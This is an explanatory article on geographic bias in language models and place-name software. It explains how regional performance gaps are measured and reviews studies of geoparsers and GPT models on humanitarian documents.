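# Geographic bias in large language models and whether stronger models narrow regional performance gaps

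## What geographic bias is and how regional gaps are measured

Geographic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer system performs on places, or judges them, depending on their location. It occurs in programs that extract place names from news reports and in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, when they answer questions about a country or city. The disadvantaged places have often been in low-income countries or outside the West. Newer models make fewer errors overall, but researchers disagree about whether the remaining errors still affect the same places more than others.

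Humanitarian agencies run into the problem when they map a crisis from text. In *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response*, Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues (2025) tested software on documents about emergencies. One document mentioned "Dar-fur", an unusual spelling of Darfur, in western Sudan, and a rule-based program placed it in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, more than 2,000 km away. The same program put "central Mediterranean" in the Philippines, possibly because the database it searched lists "central" as another name for the city of Davao. Someone looking at the map might notice errors that large. But if software misses the name of a small town, nothing appears on the map, and the people coordinating aid may never learn that a report mentioned it.

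### How a language model answers a question about a place

A large language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The parameters come to hold patterns of language and many facts, but the model contains no list of facts that a person could open and correct. When a model gives the population of Chad without using a document or search engine, it is recalling the figure from memory.

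A prompt, the text that a user or program sends to a model, can include an in-context example, which is a worked example that shows the model what to do. In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) asked 20 models for World Bank statistics on about 200 countries. They put a sample question and answer about Switzerland before every real question so that the models would reply with only a number. Such an example affects only the answer that follows and does not change the model's parameters.

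In retrieval, a program fetches documents or database entries and gives them to the model to read before it answers. For place names, it is often useful to fetch an entry from a gazetteer, a database of names and coordinates such as GeoNames. A model that gets a fact about Chad wrong from memory may get it right when given the relevant page, so a regional gap under one of these conditions may not appear under another.

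### Accuracy, judgement and omission

Researchers use "geographic bias" to mean lower accuracy on some places, unfavourable judgements of some places, or the omission of some places from a model's output. Each can occur without the others, and much confusion comes from treating evidence of one as evidence of another.

*WorldBench* measured accuracy. Averaged over its models, all released in 2023, errors were about one and a half times as large for countries in Sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America. *The silicon gaze*, by Kerche, Zook and Graham, examined judgements instead, making OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini choose between pairs of places on questions such as which has the smarter or the smellier people. Such questions have no reference answers, so a researcher can only look for a pattern in which places the model repeatedly rates worse. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026)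 also uses "regional bias" only for preferences based on location, so its results do not bear directly on factual error.

Omission shows up when a question does not specify a place. *Location Not Found* (2026) asked multilingual models questions whose answers differ by country, such as a question in French about when "the constitution" was signed. The models replaced the local answer with an American one in 6.5% of responses, and added an unrequested American answer to the correct local one in 17.5% on average. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) summarises findings that models name people, places and products from the United States more often than those of any other country, even when the question is not in English, and that their travel advice for countries with lower GDP contains fewer locations and less detail. Kerche and colleagues use the term "availability bias" for the underlying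 tendency to leave out places with little easily collected documentation.

These categories overlap somewhat. A model that gives an American date for the French constitution has omitted France and also answered incorrectly. A town that software misses in a crisis report counts as an accuracy error, because the name is in the text and a human reader can check whether the software found it. Omission in the narrower sense applies to open-ended output such as travel advice, where nobody has defined in advance what a complete answer would contain.

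The dispute over stronger models is mainly about accuracy, which can be measured by giving successive models the same questions with known answers. Better accuracy would not necessarily remove other geographic biases. A model could become as accurate about Chad as about Canada and still rank one below the other whenever a user forces it to choose.

### Scoring answers about places

Turning a report into points on a map takes two steps. Toponym recognition finds the place names, or toponyms, in the text, and geocoding then matches each name to a real location. *A pragmatic guide to geoparsing evaluation* (Gritta, Pilehvar and Collier, 2019) gives the example of a headline about a robber from Springfield who escaped from Waldo County Jail, in a story that also mentions the Maine police. Geocoding has to match "Springfield" to the small town in Maine rather than to one of the many other American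 towns with that name.

A toponym, or place name, is literal when it refers to the place itself and associative when it is only part of another name or phrase, as in "Syrian Government", whose officials might be meeting in Geneva. In the 200 news articles that Gritta and colleagues annotated, 47% of toponyms were associative. A system that maps every country name will therefore mark many places where the reported events did not happen.

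Suppose a report contains ten literal place names and the software marks eight stretches of text. Six are among the ten, and the other two are associative. The standard scores are as follows.

| Score | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What share of the ten true names did the software find? | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| False negative rate | What share of the ten did it miss? | 4 of 10, or 40% |
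| Precision | What share of its eight marks were right? | 6 of 8, or 75% |
| False discovery rate | What share of its eight marks were wrong? | 2 of 8, or 25% |

Studies often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is 67%. Software that marks text more freely usually gains recall and loses precision. In crisis work, misses are more serious than false marks because, as Cafferata and colleagues point out, an expert reviewing the output can dismiss a false mark, while a missed name may go unnoticed. The false negative rate is therefore the more useful number for comparing regions in crisis work.

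For geocoding, a common rule counts an answer as correct if it lies within 161 km (100 miles) of the true coordinates. Gritta and colleagues recommend this lenient distance because databases give different coordinates for the same place, and a stricter rule would penalise systems for those differences. Other researchers have used 5, 50 or 250 km. Under the 161 km rule, a village placed 150 km from its true position, perhaps in the wrong country, counts as correct, and an error of 200 km counts the same as an error of 10,000 km. On the dataset that Gritta and colleagues built, the best scores were 95% of names within 161 km and a mean error of 188 km. For both to hold, the other 5% must have missed by at least 700 km on average. Gritta and colleagues therefore advise also reporting the mean error and a measure on a logarithmic scale, which gives the few very large errors less weight.

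Errors in the two steps also compound. If software finds 90% of the names and places 90% of those correctly, it correctly places only 81% of all the names.

Questions about national statistics need another measure, since a wrong answer can be close or far off. *WorldBench* divides the difference between the model's number and the true one by the larger of the two. If a country has 10 million people and the model answers 8 million, the error is 0.2. The result always lies between 0 and 1, so researchers can average errors across quantities as different as population and unemployment.

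### Sorting countries into groups

A regional performance gap is a difference in error or accuracy between groups of countries on the same task, so measuring one requires choosing the groups. Many studies use the World Bank's division of countries into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high income. The Bank bases these groups on gross national income per person in the previous calendar year and revises them every July. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) describes the current edition, which covers 218 economies. Six countries moved up a group this year, though not always because they had grown richer. Togo left the low-income group mainly because new census results cut the estimate of its population by 11.7%, which raised its calculated income per person.

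The low-income group has also shrunk, from 30% of economies in 1987 to 11% now, or about two dozen. "Low income" can therefore refer to different countries in two studies a few years apart, and the gap between income groups can change even if the models do not.

Regional gaps can also be measured by continent. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists of facts, found models weakest on African and Asian material and strong on South American material, an order that income alone would not predict. North American content makes up 78% of the benchmark, so a model's overall score is a very poor measure of how it performs on the regions where it is weakest.

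Once the groups are fixed, a common measure of the gap is the largest error rate minus the smallest. If a system misses 12% of names in low-income countries, 9% in lower-middle, 7% in upper-middle and 4% in high-income ones, the gap is 8 percentage points. A gap of zero would mean equal performance. The gap would also be 8 points if the system missed 12% in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones, so readers need each group's error rate to tell whether low-income countries do worse.

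### What "closing the gap" can mean

A newer model can close the gap on one measure but not on another, even when there are only two groups and the data are not in doubt. The following invented results for an older and a newer model show how.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in rich countries | 20% | 5% |
| Errors in poor countries | 30% | 10% |
| Difference in errors | 10 points | 5 points |
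| Ratio of errors, poor to rich | 1.5 | 2 |
| Ratio of correct answers, rich to poor | 1.14 | 1.06 |

The difference in error rates between poor and rich countries halved, from 10 points to 5, but the ratio rose from 1.5 to 2. This happened because errors fell by three quarters in rich countries (from 20% to 5%) and by only two thirds in poor ones (from 30% to 10%). To keep the ratio at 1.5, errors in poor countries would have had to fall to 7.5%, leaving a difference of 2.5 points.

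The last row of the table shows that even the ratio shrinks when it is calculated from correct answers instead of errors. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* notes that the size of a relative inequality in disease likewise depends on whether one counts the sick or the healthy. Two papers on the same models could therefore reach opposite conclusions simply because one reports accuracy and the other error.

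Public health researchers have long documented gaps that narrow in absolute terms but widen in relative terms. *Measuring health disparities* (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015) gives the example of infant mortality in the United States. Between 1950 and 1988, the difference between the rates for Black and white infants fell from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, while the Black rate rose from 1.64 to 2.07 times the white rate.

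The difference and the ratio suit different questions. The difference is more useful for judging consequences. In the invented example, the extra misses in poor countries fall from 100 to 50 for every 1,000 place names in each group, a real gain for anyone mapping a crisis there. The ratio shows how the remaining errors are distributed. With equal numbers of names in the two groups, poor countries account for 60% of the older model's errors and 67% of the newer one's. Moonesinghe and Beckles advise looking at both measures, and show that when rates are falling in both groups, a disparity can disappear entirely only if the relative measure also falls.

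*Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* notes that small differences between groups are almost inevitable when the overall rate is very low or very high, and the same applies to near-perfect test scores. If no group's error rate exceeds 2%, the difference cannot exceed 2 percentage points. So a gap may vanish because the test has become too easy, and a harder test of the same model might bring it back. The ratio of error rates, by contrast, can make a small gap look large. One error in 100 against two in 100 is a ratio of 2, even though the groups differ by a single error.

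When groups are small, gaps can appear by chance. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that the largest-minus-smallest gap and several other common summaries overstate the true disparity, most of all when some groups contain few observations. For example, if a system misses exactly 10% of names in every group and a test has 50 names in each of four groups, chance will typically move each group's measured rate by about 4 points in either direction. The highest and lowest rates will typically be about 9 points apart, although the true gap is zero. That spread rises to over 11 points with seven groups of 50 names and falls to under 1 point with four groups of 5,000.

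The humanitarian documents have this weakness. Fewer than 2% of their literal place names are in Europe, so a handful of false marks there can make the European false discovery rate very high.

Chance also distorts comparisons between an old model and a new one. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) describe a case in which the old model treats two demographic groups equally and the new one opens a gap of 5 points. With 500 observations in one group and 2,000 in the other, sampling noise makes the old model appear to have a gap of about 2 points, so an audit would, on average, report an increase of only 3. Repeating the audit over many periods and averaging the results does not remove the error. Ceross and Zhu also warn that a gap can narrow because the better-served group got worse, which is visible only when each group's rate is reported separately.

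Researchers disagree about whether stronger models narrow regional gaps. Some argue that the gap closes, because the strongest models, with suitable instructions, make about as few errors on poor countries as on rich ones. Others argue that it persists, because models still know less about Africa and much of Asia even as their overall scores rise. A third group argues that models do not consistently make more errors on poorer places, since on some tasks they do at least as well on poorer or non-Western places as on Western ones.

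## Place-name software before large language models

Before about 2023, people who wanted to map the places mentioned in a text usually used a specialised program called a geoparser. Language models now outperform geoparsers, but the older programs remain relevant because much of the evidence that place-name software favours richer countries comes from tests of them, and researchers still use them as a baseline for newer models.

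A geoparser first found the place names in a text (toponym recognition) and then matched each one to a location (geocoding). For recognition, developers trained a program to label the names of people, organisations and places, using articles in which human annotators had marked the names. The program learned which words and surrounding phrases usually go with a place. Shan, Bauer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do "English" Named Entity Recognizers Work Well on Global Englishes?* that most English training sets of this kind contain American or British text. For geocoding, the geoparser looked up each name in a gazetteer, usually GeoNames, and chose one of the entries. It could not choose a place that was missing from the gazetteer, and gazetteers cover some countries more thinly than others. Even when the right place was listed, the geoparser might have to pick it from many entries with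 the same name. Kamalloo and Rafiei (2018), in *A Coherent Unsupervised Model for Toponym Resolution*, counted 97 entries for "Paris" in GeoNames.

### Choosing the most populous place

The simplest way to choose among the entries is to take the one with the largest population. Kamalloo and Rafiei show how this fails with an article that mentions Toronto, London and Kingston. A human reader would guess that all three are in Ontario, Canada. The population rule gets Toronto right but places London in England and Kingston in Jamaica.

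The rule favors the larger of two places that share a name, whichever country is richer. It picks Kingston in Jamaica over Kingston in Ontario, even though Jamaica is much poorer than Canada, and Lima in Peru over Lima in Ohio. It would also pick a city abroad over a village in Chad with the same name. This last case matters most in humanitarian work, because reports often concern villages and refugee camps that few outsiders have heard of.

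Developers kept the rule because it often works. Wang and Hu (2020), in *Are We There Yet?*, used it in three geoparsers and tested them on several collections of text. In 229 news articles about disease outbreaks, where most names refer to major cities or countries, the rule placed about 65% of the recognised places within 161 km of the right location. In a collection of short web sentences with highly ambiguous American names, it placed no more than 3% that close. The best of the other geoparsers placed only 11% that close in those sentences, so the rule was not the only cause of the errors.

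Many geoparsers treated population as one clue among several. The Edinburgh Geoparser also considered the type of place and its distance from other places mentioned in the text. Gritta, Pilehvar and colleagues (2017), in *What's missing in geographical parsing?*, tested this geoparser on WikToR, a collection of 5,000 Wikipedia articles about places, many of which have a namesake at least 1,000 km away. The Edinburgh Geoparser placed 42% of names within 161 km of the correct location, compared with 76% on a collection of local newspaper stories. GeoTxt, which gives priority to larger places, placed 18% within that distance on WikToR, compared with 68% on the newspaper stories. Geoparsers sometimes failed even when the text contained useful context. In one news story that mentioned the police department of Athens, Texas, they placed Athens in Greece, although the next sentence contained the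 clue to the right state.

### Recall place by place

In 2019 the winning entry in a geoparsing competition scored over 90% on precision, recall and F1 for recognizing place names in 45 biomedical articles. Wang and Hu asked whether the problem was close to solved. Their results gave reason for doubt, because the winning system's F1 score was 92% on disease news but 76% on a collection of tweets.

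Liu, Janowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Geoparsing*, objected that an overall score can hide failures in particular regions because it counts every mention of a place equally, wherever the place is. They therefore scored each location separately, testing one neural network and one off-the-shelf tool at each step.

| Step | Systems | Test texts |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | spaCy 2.1, a general language-processing toolkit; NeuroTPR, a neural network for social media posts | GeoCorpora, 2,122 tweets |
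| Geocoding | Edinburgh Geoparser 1.2, which follows hand-written rules; CamCoder, a neural network | LGL, 588 articles from local newspapers; GeoVirus, the 229 articles on disease outbreaks; WikToR |

For recognition, the score was recall. With both systems, more than half of the locations had a recall between 0 and 0.1.

That looks much worse than the overall figures, such as the 47% recall that Wang and Hu measured for spaCy on 1,639 of the GeoCorpora tweets. The two results are compatible because a few famous places account for many of the mentions. Suppose a set of tweets names one country 90 times and ten towns once each, and the software always finds the country and never finds a town. Its overall recall is 90%, but its recall is zero for ten of the eleven locations.

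The method is harsh in two ways. A location that appears only once can score only 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues also required exact matches, so software that marked "Helmand" where the annotators had marked "Helmand Province" got no credit. The result is still good evidence that both tools missed a great many less prominent places, but it does not show where those places were.

### Hot and cold spots

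To find out where recall was high or low, Liu and colleagues used the Getis-Ord statistic, which detects clusters of similar values on a map. For every location, it compares the values at that location and its nearest neighbours, here eight of them, with the average for the whole dataset. In a large dataset, their formula comes to approximately

z = 3 × (local average − overall average) ÷ standard deviation

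where 3 is the square root of the nine locations in the local average. A z above 1.96 indicates a hot spot, and one below −1.96 a cold spot, at 95% confidence. For example, if recall averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.45, nine neighbouring locations that all score 0.9 give a z of 3.3, a hot spot. Nine that all score zero give −2.7, a cold spot.

Most of spaCy's hot spots were in the United States, Britain and Malaysia. Its cold spots included Bahrain, Qatar, India and several South American countries near the equator. The United States and Britain also had cold spots, near places where recall was high. NeuroTPR had a larger share of cold spots, and it too had both hot and cold spots in those two countries.

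The pattern fits a bias towards well-known English-speaking places better than it fits a ranking by income. Bahrain and Qatar are rich, and Malaysia was middle-income at the time. The map is less reliable where the tweets mention few places. The eight nearest neighbours there may be hundreds of kilometres away or across a border, so one cold spot may combine results from several countries.

Datasets for place-name software often had thin geographic coverage. Liu and colleagues divided each country into squares 10 km wide and compared the distribution of places in GeoCorpora, a test set of about two thousand tweets, with that in GeoNames, a database of millions of places. On a scale from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap), the median country scored 0.96. The difference in size made a high score almost inevitable, but the score still shows how little of most countries the test set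 covered. The median was 0.49 for the 1.4 million Wikipedia articles that CamCoder's developers used as training data.

### A map that seems to have been read backwards

For geocoding, Liu and colleagues calculated the median error distance for each location and looked for clusters in the same way. They found only cold spots, which were mostly in the United States with the LGL news stories, and in the United States, Canada, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand with WikToR. CamCoder had more cold spots than the Edinburgh Geoparser, spread over more of the world. They concluded that geocoding was biased against many regions, and that CamCoder was more biased than the Edinburgh Geoparser and failed in more regions, such as South America and Africa.

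This conclusion appears to reverse the meaning of the map. The mapping software's documentation, Esri's *How Hot Spot Analysis (Getis-Ord Gi\*) works*, explains that a negative score indicates a cluster of low values, or cold spot. A cold spot therefore means poor results for recall but good results for error distance. The replication instructions, reproducible-agile's *Geoparsing*, use the raw median error distance as the input and mention no change of sign.

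Suppose the error distance averages 1,000 km, with a standard deviation of 1,200 km, and nine neighbouring locations each have an error of 10 km. Their z is about −2.5, so the map shows a cold spot where the geocoding is nearly perfect. On this reading, CamCoder's wider spread of cold spots means that it had clusters of small errors in more parts of the world, and the lack of hot spots means that large errors did not form significant clusters anywhere. The maps are therefore not evidence that geocoding was worse in Africa or South America. The concentration of cold spots in the United States on LGL is also to be expected, since that collection mentions American locations 3,252 times and Russian locations, the next most frequent, 166 times.

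A separate comparison of ambiguous names avoids this problem by measuring how much the errors vary among places with the same name. For the places called Newport in WikToR, the standard deviation of the error was 5,705 km with the Edinburgh Geoparser and 145 km with CamCoder. For Springfield, CamCoder's standard deviation was 2,771 km, so it could place one Springfield almost correctly and another thousands of kilometres from its true location. But the ten names compared include Clinton, Greenville and Jefferson County, which are typical of the United States, so the comparison provides little information about poorer countries.

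### Tests on humanitarian documents

The texts that aid agencies use differ from tweets and local news. Belliardo, Kalimeri and Mejova (2023), in *Leave no Place Behind*, assembled 469 English humanitarian documents in which specialists had marked 11,025 place names, most often Libya, Syria, Tripoli and Afghanistan. To save time, the specialists corrected labels suggested by two existing tools, spaCy and a version of the neural language model RoBERTa trained to label names in Wikipedia. They could more easily overlook names that both tools had missed. Cafferata and colleagues later re-tested such tools on nearly all of these documents and found that some labels were missing, incomplete or wrongly marked as literal.

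Belliardo and colleagues then fine-tuned both tools by continuing their training on examples from the new documents. They did this ten times, each time holding back a different part of the documents for testing. In a harder version, they held back whole countries, so the tools had seen no project documents from the countries on which they were tested. In the F1 scores below, a partial match requires only that the software's mark overlap the correct one.

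| System and scoring | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning, new countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy, exact match | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| RoBERTa, exact match | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| spaCy, partial match | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa, partial match | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Tuning made missed names much rarer. Under exact matching, spaCy's miss rate fell from 43% to 20%. Most of the improvement carried over to new countries, which suggests that the tools had learned more about this type of document than about particular place names. After tuning, both tools recognised Am-Timan hospital, in Chad, as a location, and RoBERTa stopped labelling a ship called the VOS Theia as a place. These scores combine all countries, so they do not show whether tuning helped poor countries more than rich ones.

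For geocoding, the team wrote a set of rules called FeatureRank. It prefers capitals, then countries, then places in the country that the document seems to be about, and it breaks any remaining ties by population. This lets it choose a small town over a bigger place with the same name abroad, unless the bigger place is a capital. It would still take "Kingston" to mean the capital of Jamaica. FeatureRank was correct for 79% of 543 names, compared with 58% and 22% for two earlier methods.

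FeatureRank was right on all 29 places in the United States and Europe, and on 84% of places elsewhere. If its true accuracy had been 84% everywhere, the chance of getting all 29 right would have been less than 1%, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But names from the same document are not independent tests, and the Western names may have been easier, for instance if more of them were countries or capitals.

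FeatureRank also seems to have over-reported the West. Only 69% of the places it put in the United States or Europe belonged there, compared with 80% of its placements elsewhere. It found all 29 Western places, so a precision of 69% implies about 42 Western placements, of which roughly 13 were wrong. An aid agency's map would have shown every Western location correctly, along with some false ones.

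Results for individual countries did not follow income. FeatureRank's accuracy was 100% for places in Afghanistan, Libya, Colombia and Ecuador and 0% for places in Panama, Mexico and Paraguay. Belliardo and colleagues suspect that similar place names across Latin America caused the failures. The preference for the document's main country may have contributed, since it would tend to place a Paraguayan town in Colombia when the report was about Colombia.

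In 6,733 documents without labels for the correct locations, RoBERTa's output contained 55% fewer matches in the United States after tuning. Matches rose by 102% in Morocco, 64% in Myanmar and 14% in Sudan, but also by 90% in South Korea, a rich country. Belliardo and colleagues suggest that tuning may have removed a Western bias, but they say that without true labels they cannot tell whether accuracy improved or a new bias appeared.

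Tuning trained the tools to ignore names such as "Syrian Government", which the specialists had marked as associative. This may be a simpler explanation for part of the drop. Humanitarian documents often mention American agencies and officials, so a tool that stops mapping "US Government" will report fewer American places even if it finds no more villages in Sudan.

### English-language news from other regions

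Shan and colleagues compared regions using checked labels, which the match counts lacked. They collected 1,075 articles from English-language news outlets around the world and had annotators mark the names of people, organisations and places, among other things. They then trained name-recognition software on CoNLL, a widely used set of British news articles, and tested it on both collections. The version built on RoBERTa scored as follows (F1, in per cent).

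| Test articles | Trained on CoNLL | Trained on CoNLL and worldwide news |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL | 92.5 | 92.0 |
| Asia | 85.2 | 92.3 |
| Latin America | 83.2 | 89.7 |
| Africa | 83.1 | 89.3 |
| Middle East | 82.8 | 88.7 |
| Indigenous news, Oceania and Canada | 76.1 | 87.3 |

These scores cover every type of name. For places alone, the score of an older program called CoreNLP fell from 91% on the British articles to 80% on the worldwide ones. It recovered to 86% once the training data included both sets of articles.

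Differences in style and labelling, rather than geography, must account for some of the drop in scores between collections, because software trained only on the worldwide articles had an F1 of only 76% on the British ones. The comparison among the other regions is fairer because their articles went through the same labelling process. The weakest results among them came from Indigenous news in Oceania and Canada, while Africa, Latin America and the Middle East were within half a point of one another. The software mistook Garma, an Indigenous festival in northern Australia, for a place. When the researchers replaced the word with "Thanksgiving" in the same sentence, the software classified it correctly.

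A lack of familiar names in the training data explains both this pattern and the older record as a whole better than national income does. Tools trained on American and British news did worse on text from elsewhere and often missed obscure places. The tests by Liu, Belliardo, Shan and their colleagues do not show whether errors rose steadily from rich countries to poor ones, because none reported error rates by income group against checked labels. Cafferata and colleagues later compared several of these tools across geographic and socioeconomic groups, using corrected labels for the humanitarian documents. They cite a 2023 study by Belliardo, Kalimeri and Mejova as having shown that such software over-represents richer and English-speaking regions. The match counts in that study are consistent with the claim but do not establish it, and its checked geocoding test included only 29 Western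 places.

By 2023, general-purpose language models had begun to replace these tools. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Foundation Models for Geospatial Artificial Intelligence* (Mai, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested several of OpenAI's GPT models on toponym recognition, with eight worked examples in the prompt. On one test, GPT-3 beat the best specialised system by 8.7%. On another, the largest version of the older GPT-2 beat NeuroTPR by more than 2.5%, although NeuroTPR's developers had trained it on 599 labelled tweets and sentences from 3,000 Wikipedia articles. ChatGPT, the newest model tested, did markedly worse on both tests. Each score covered a whole collection, with no breakdown by region.

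## The case that strong models close the gap: place names in humanitarian reports

The argument that strong models close the gap rests on the difference between extracting facts from a text and recalling them. A model that answers from memory depends on its training text, which covers some countries much better than others. But a report from Chad supplies the place names and often a good deal about where the places are. A model that uses this information well enough could do about as well on Chad as on Canada, even if its training text contained far less about Chad.

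A humanitarian report might include a sentence like this invented one: "Fighting forced 300 families to leave Kelwa for a camp two hours' walk from Abéché." A reader who has never heard of Kelwa can tell that it is a place, because families lived there and left. To put it on a map, the reader has to know or look up that Abéché is in eastern Chad, then search a gazetteer for a Kelwa nearby. Neither task requires prior knowledge of Kelwa.

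Models need such clues because they recall locations poorly. *GPSBench* (2026) gave 14 models geographic coordinates and asked for the place. GPT-5.1 named the right country 81% of the time but the right city only 13% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on cities, reached 23%. Recall is also uneven across places. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more errors about Cairo, Kabul and Sucre than about New York. A little context can reduce errors substantially. In *Large Multi-modal Model Cartographic Map Comprehension for Textual Locality Georeferencing* (2025), adding the region to a written description of a locality cut GPT-4o's average error from 156 km to 40 km.

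### From a document to points on a map

Cafferata and colleagues tested whether language models still do worse on poorer regions when they read humanitarian documents. They used 467 English documents with about 8,000 literal place names, drawn from HumSet, a collection of 15,661 reports, news articles and official papers about humanitarian work.

The pipeline first cuts each document into short pieces, because language models make more mistakes when they have to reproduce long passages. It cuts at the blank lines between paragraphs and, if the pieces are still too long, at full stops, then commas, and finally spaces.

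The language model then receives each piece with a prompt that defines a literal place name and gives rules and examples. The model should, for instance, mark refugee camps and phrases such as "southern Spain" but ignore the "US" in "US Supreme Court". Cafferata and colleagues tried two forms of output, a list of the names the model found and a copy of the whole piece with marks around each name.

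The model's list does not show where each name occurred in the text, so another program has to find them. Suppose a report describes an aid convoy that leaves Goma, passes through Bukavu and Kigali, and returns to Goma, but the model lists Goma twice, then Bukavu, then Kigali. A program that matched each name to its next occurrence would match both Gomas and then find no Bukavu after the second. The team's program compares every way of matching the list to the text in order, allowing for skipped names, and keeps the one that matches the most names. Here it would skip the second Goma in the list and match the other three names. It then joins neighbouring names, so "Milan, Naples, and Rome" becomes a single item.

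For the geocoding, Cafferata and colleagues used an agent, which is a language model that can use other software repeatedly and decide after each result what to do next. The agent receives a marked item with the surrounding text and searches GeoNames for the name, limiting the search to one country if the text suggests which. It then selects an entry. Once it has covered every place in the item, it stops and gives a reason. It may take up to 15 actions, and its instructions allow two searches per place. Cafferata and colleagues do not name the model behind the agent, so the geocoding results cannot show how much the model's strength matters. They tested the agent on 47 of the documents, containing 969 names, and compared it with the rule-based program that Belliardo and colleagues had written for the same kind of text.

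### Missed names

The recognition results strongly support the view that stronger models close the gap. The table gives the percentage of literal names each system missed and the gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst continents.

| System | Asia | Africa | Americas | Europe | Gap | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy MD | 28 | 25 | 11 | 6 | 22 | 26 | 7 |
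| spaCy transformer | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| spaCy transformer, tuned | 4 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, list | 15 | 14 | 10 | 13 | 5 | 14 | 10 |
| GPT-4o, marked copy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5, marked copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The older spaCy MD missed more than a quarter of the place names in Asia and 6% of those in Europe. GPT-5 missed 1 to 2% everywhere, and slightly fewer in low-income countries than in high-income ones. An aid agency switching from spaCy MD to GPT-5 would find about 25 more of every 100 place names in low-income countries and about 5 more in high-income ones.

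Much of this improvement did not need a large language model. The pretrained spaCy transformer, a smaller specialised program that uses the same type of neural network as large language models, had a gap of 6 points. This was 16 points smaller than spaCy MD's gap, out of a total reduction of 21 points with GPT-5. But the transformer did not improve on spaCy MD in relative terms. It missed 9% of names in lower-middle-income countries and 2% in high-income ones, a ratio of 4.5, while the largest ratio between income groups for spaCy MD was 3.7. As far as rounded percentages can show, GPT-5 removed the disadvantage of poorer countries in both absolute and relative terms.

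The form of the output mattered about as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o missed 10 to 15% of names when it returned a list and 1 to 4% when it copied out the text and marked the names. Cafferata and colleagues suggest that copying every word makes it harder to skip a name. But copying also led GPT-4o to produce many more false positives, and its precision fell from 90% to 75%. GPT-5's precision barely changed, at 88% for lists and 87% for marked copies, which was its clearest advantage over GPT-4o. The team also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two DeepSeek models but published regional results only for GPT-4o and GPT-5, so the evidence of near-equal recognition across regions comes from those two models.

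Europe accounted for fewer than 2% of the literal names, or under 160, so the difference between missing 0% and missing 2% there is about three names. This small sample may also explain why further training on humanitarian documents raised the spaCy transformer's misses in Europe from 0% to 9% while reducing them in Asia and Africa. The gap stayed at 6 points, but Europe now had the higher miss rate.

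The scoring was also lenient, which could hide missed villages. It accepted partial matches, and the answer key treated a list of places as one item, so a model that marked only the first of three towns in a list would score a full hit. When Cafferata and colleagues required the exact phrase, GPT-5 found 83% of the items instead of 99%. Many of the additional misses must come from harmless differences, such as leaving out the word "province", but the team did not break down the exact-match scores by region.

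### Why Europe appears to do so badly

Europe looks far worse than anywhere else on false marks. GPT-5's false discovery rate, the share of marked places that were wrong, was 73% in Europe, compared with 17% in Africa and 21% in Asia. Every other system had the same problem, with European rates between 53% and 79%.

The main cause is the small number of true European names. Suppose a program finds every true name on two continents and also makes 100 false marks on each. If the first continent has 1,900 true names, 100 of its 2,000 marks are wrong, a false discovery rate of 5%. If the second has 100 true names, the same number of false marks gives a rate of 50%.

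Software also has many chances to make this kind of mistake in humanitarian documents, which often mention European donors and agencies, such as the Norwegian Refugee Council, when describing events elsewhere. Such names are associative, and a program that marks "Norwegian" as a location adds a false point in Europe.

The false discovery rate is therefore poor evidence that models read European place names badly, but it does describe a real fault in the resulting map, where most of the European points would be spurious. GPT-5 did little to fix this. Its gap between continents was 56 points, smaller than the 66 points of spaCy MD but larger than the 44 points of GPT-4o with lists. The regional rates may also be somewhat too high. Only 13% of GPT-5's marks were wrong overall, a lower rate than on any single continent, so the regional figures must leave out many correct marks or count them differently.

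### An answer key built with help from the contestants

Cafferata and colleagues had to correct the earlier labels for these documents before using them. One annotator compared the old labels with the list output of GPT-4o and settled each difference. A second annotator then compared the result with the output of the pretrained spaCy transformer. Reviewing differences is much faster than reading every document, but it gives those two systems an advantage.

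If GPT-4o found a true name that the old labels lacked, the annotator could add it to the key, and GPT-4o would later get credit for it. A true name found only by GPT-5 or Claude would not be added, so the test would count it as an error. The influence could extend to the exact wording of each item, since annotators chose between versions that the software had proposed. Under exact matching, GPT-4o with lists had the highest precision of any system, at 87%, compared with 73 to 76% for GPT-5. A biased key would produce such a difference, but the result does not prove that the key caused it.

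GPT-5's low miss rate is more credible because its output was not used to build the key. The rate could still be too low, because a name that the original annotators, GPT-4o and the spaCy transformer all missed would not be in the key, and missing it would not count against any system. For example, if a district has 100 true names and the key contains 95 of them, a model that finds 94 of those and one of the other five has a measured miss rate of about 1% and a true miss rate of 5%. The names missing from the key are probably those of small, obscure places, so the underestimate would be larger in the regions that most concern humanitarian agencies.

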